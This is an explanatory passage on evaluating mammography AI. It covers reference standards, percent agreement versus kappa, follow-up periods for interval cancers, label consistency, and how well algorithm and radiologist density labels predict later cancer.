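Tejani and colleagues recommend "reference standard" instead of "ground truth" because medical labels may be uncertain. They ask authors to explain how they obtained the reference standard, why they chose it and what errors it might contain. They also ask for the number and qualifications of the people who labelled the images, and for a description of how variation within and between readers was measured and how disagreements were resolved.

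The FDA's 2007 guidance uses "reference standard" more narrowly, for the best available method of establishing whether a condition is present. Experts decide which methods qualify, and an expert panel can sometimes construct a standard if none exists. One radiologist's density label could therefore be the reference standard in a journal article and a "non-reference standard" in an FDA submission. If the comparison label isn't a reference standard, the FDA says researchers should not use the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity".

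Researchers should report positive and negative percent agreement instead of sensitivity and specificity. The arithmetic is the same, but the terms don't imply that the comparison label is right. On the 200 mammograms, the radiologist called 94 dense and the algorithm called 82 of those dense, so positive agreement is 87%. The radiologist called 106 non-dense and the algorithm agreed on 92, so negative agreement is also 87%. The percentages depend on whose labels are used as the reference. The radiologist agreed with 82 of the algorithm's 96 dense labels, which is 85%. Positive agreement can also differ from sensitivity, as in the FDA's example, where the new test's positive agreement with the older test is 90.9% but its real sensitivity is 86.3%.

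Positive and negative percent agreement give information that kappa doesn't. FDA guidance describes two tests that each match the comparison method on 552 of 572 people, and both have a kappa of 0.78. One test is positive for 40 of the 59 people the comparison method calls positive (68%), and the other for 40 of 41 (98%). For this reason, the FDA discourages reporting kappa or overall agreement alone.

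Percent agreement also changes with the mix of cases. When the FDA example includes four times as many people without the condition, positive agreement falls from 90.9% to 76.8%, although neither test has changed. The FDA guidance covers only tests with two possible results, so it applies directly to dense versus non-dense classification but not to the four density categories.

### Checking lesion labels against biopsy and follow-up

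Doctors rarely biopsy a lesion that looks benign, so biopsies alone reveal false alarms much more easily than missed cancers. In the skin study, all four dermatologists had diagnosed cancer in every biopsied lesion, so the biopsies couldn't have found a cancer they had missed.

No clinic can biopsy a random sample of women with normal mammograms, so researchers rely on follow-up to find missed cancers, and its length affects the result. Kerlikowske, Scott and colleagues (2018), in *Automated and Clinical Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System Density Measures*, counted interval cancers for 12 months after a negative mammogram. The Australian study counted them for 24 months, and a Dutch study, *Comparison of three algorithms to measure breast density on mammograms*, for 30 months.

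A cancer that appears after 20 months counts against the negative reading in the Australian and Dutch studies but not in the American one. Longer follow-up finds more of the cancers that readers missed, but also includes some that were too small to see, or hadn't started, at the time of the mammogram. Researchers should use the same follow-up period for the algorithm and the readers, and state how long it was.

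### Checking density labels for consistency

A woman's breast density usually changes slowly, so repeated mammograms allow a partial check on density labels without a biopsy. *Artificial intelligence and consistency in patient care* (Holley, Cardoza and colleagues, 2025) covers 61,177 American women who each had at least three screening examinations between 2016 and 2021. Thirty-nine radiologists had assigned density categories in routine practice, and the researchers later ran a commercial algorithm on the same 214,158 examinations. They classed each woman's labels as constant, rising, falling, or "bi-directional" (both rising and falling).

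| Women | Labels constant: algorithm | Labels constant: radiologists | Bi-directional: algorithm | Bi-directional: radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All women, four categories | 81.0% | 56.8% | 4.9% | 15.3% |
| All women, dense or non-dense | 89.9% | 76.1% | 2.5% | 8.8% |
| Same radiologist each time, four categories | 81.4% | 67.0% | 4.5% | 8.9% |

The last row is the fairest comparison because it compares one algorithm with one radiologist at a time. The algorithm was still more consistent, but by a smaller margin. The bi-directional labels are the stronger evidence because few women's breast density really both rises and falls within five years.

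Three of the seven authors worked for Whiterabbit.ai, which makes the algorithm, and the lead author worked for the practice that supplied the mammograms. The test also favours software, because a fixed program doesn't get tired or change its threshold from day to day.

Consistency also doesn't show that the labels are correct. A program that put every woman in category B would give 100% of them constant labels. An algorithm whose threshold was one category too low would also be consistent, and the same women would get the wrong notice every year.

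Some changes in density are real. Kerlikowske and colleagues cite an average fall of about 2% a year, and Holley and colleagues describe a woman whose category rose after apparent weight loss. They also cite research in which women whose density category fell had a lower risk of cancer than women whose category stayed the same or rose. An algorithm that missed such changes would look better on this test but be less useful for predicting cancer. Holley and colleagues didn't compare either set of labels with later cancers, so their study can't show whether the algorithm's steadier labels were more informative.

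Software does less well on another consistency check, which is whether it puts a woman's two breasts in the same density category. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI performs well in breast screening, but density complicates the picture* reports a 2026 study by Larsen and colleagues of 200,000 Norwegian screening examinations. The software, Transpara, put the left and right breasts in different categories in 18.5% of examinations. Some of these differences may be real, but a clinic still needs a rule for choosing one category. Volpara's setting for the fourth edition of BI-RADS averages the two breasts, while its fifth-edition setting uses the denser one.

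The Norwegian software also put 6.7% of examinations from Hologic machines in the densest group, compared with 3.3% from Siemens machines. The machines were at different centres and imaged different women, so the equipment may not be the cause of the difference.

### Checking density labels against later cancer

If an algorithm's density labels are better than radiologists' at predicting later cancers or cancers that a mammogram will miss, that is a reason to prefer the algorithm even when its kappa with radiologists is low.

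Kerlikowske and colleagues made this comparison for 1,609 women with cancers found at screening, 351 with interval cancers and 4,409 similar women without cancer. Radiologists had graded density in routine practice, and Volpara graded the same mammograms, taken six months to five years before the diagnosis. The C-statistic in the table is the probability that a statistical model gives a higher risk to a woman who develops cancer than to a similar woman who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The models also included age, body mass index and family history, so density accounts for only part of each figure.

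| Measure | Volpara's categories | Radiologists' categories |
|---|---|---|
| C-statistic, interval cancers | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| C-statistic, cancers found at screening | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Cancers that mammography detected, category A | 93% | 92% |
| Category B | 90% | 90% |
| Category C | 82% | 78% |
| Category D | 63% | 64% |

The two sets of labels did equally well, although they often differed for individual women. Among the San Francisco women in the study, Volpara's category D contained 46% of the interval cancers and 20% of the women without cancer, compared with 33% and 11% for the radiologists' category D. If the clinic offered MRI to everyone in category D, it would reach more women with a hidden cancer by using Volpara's labels, but it would also scan nearly twice as many women without one. The clinic would have to decide how many extra scans are worth it.

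Other studies differ on which labels predict cancer better. Romanov, Howell and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing percent breast density assessments of an AI-based method*, compared an AI model's percent density estimates with those of expert readers, using data from 1,328 women. The model agreed more closely with one reader than two readers agreed with each other. About 95% of the differences between the model and the reader were within roughly 21 percentage points either way, compared with about 30 points between two readers. Yet the model predicted cancer only about as well as one reader did (matched C-statistic 0.628 against 0.624).

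The remaining studies point in different directions:

| Study | Comparison | Which predicted cancer better |
|---|---|---|
| *A comparison of five methods of measuring mammographic density* | Readers' visual percentage against four other methods, three of them fully automated | Readers, for cancers found at the first screening |
| *Quantitative breast density analysis to predict interval and node-positive cancers* | One radiologist's score from 0 to 100 against software's volume of dense tissue | Software |
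| *A Case-Control Study to Add Volumetric or Clinical Mammographic Density* | Radiologists' BI-RADS categories against software's percentage of dense volume | Neither |

In the comparison of five methods, women in the top fifth of the readers' estimates had 4.37 times the odds of cancer of women in the bottom fifth (95% confidence interval 2.72 to 7.03). The study that favoured software compared it with only one radiologist, so another radiologist might have done better or worse. Both studies also used a continuous scale for the visual scores, which can carry more information than four categories.

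Density categories on their own predict cancer only weakly, so it is hard to show that one set of categories predicts it better than another. In the Dutch study, three programs graded the breast density of 61,514 women, 777 of whom developed breast cancer. Programs from different companies put the same woman in the same category only 64% to 75% of the time, with quadratic kappas of 0.73 to 0.80, but their C-statistics for cancer were almost identical, at 0.53 to 0.55.

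The programs differed mainly in how many women they put in category D. Volpara's fifth-edition setting put 8.4% there, and iCAD, another commercial program, put 3.1%. An MRI programme would need capacity for 5,177 of these women if it used that Volpara setting and 1,916 if it used iCAD. Cancer occurred in 1.7% of the larger group and 1.9% of the smaller one.

The cancer data don't show which of these cutoffs is right. Volpara put 5,177 women in category D, and at least one other program or setting graded 3,861 of them lower. Those 3,861 women developed cancer at 1.46 times the rate of women in category B, almost the same as the 1.47 for Volpara's whole D group. Some women whom other software put in C therefore seem to have had the same risk as women whom every program put in D.

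The Norwegian researchers avoided the question of where the density cutoff belongs by deciding in advance what share of examinations each group would contain. According to DenseBreast-info's *Reduced AI Performance in Dense Breasts* (2026), they put 5% in the densest group, 40% in each of the next two, and 15% in the least dense. Interval cancers rose from 0.5 per 1,000 examinations in the least dense group to 3.1 in the densest, so the software's ranking is informative about which women's cancers screening misses. But any program that ranked breasts reasonably well would show such a rise, and the fixed 5% doesn't show whether those women belong in category D.

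The same software also scored each mammogram for signs of cancer. Between 33% and 41% of the mammograms from women who later had an interval cancer received the highest score, 10. DenseBreast-info concludes that this score would be better than density for deciding who should get extra scans. Its usefulness would depend on how many women without cancer also score 10.

In 2025 RSNA announced results for an AI model that predicts five-year cancer risk directly from the mammogram. The senior author was Constance Lehman, whose team had built the Boston density algorithm. Across more than 245,000 screening mammograms, women in the model's high-risk group had over four times the cancer incidence of women at average risk, while incidence differed only modestly by breast density alone. Researchers can judge such a model by comparing its predictions with the cancers that later appear, so they don't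 need radiologists' labels.
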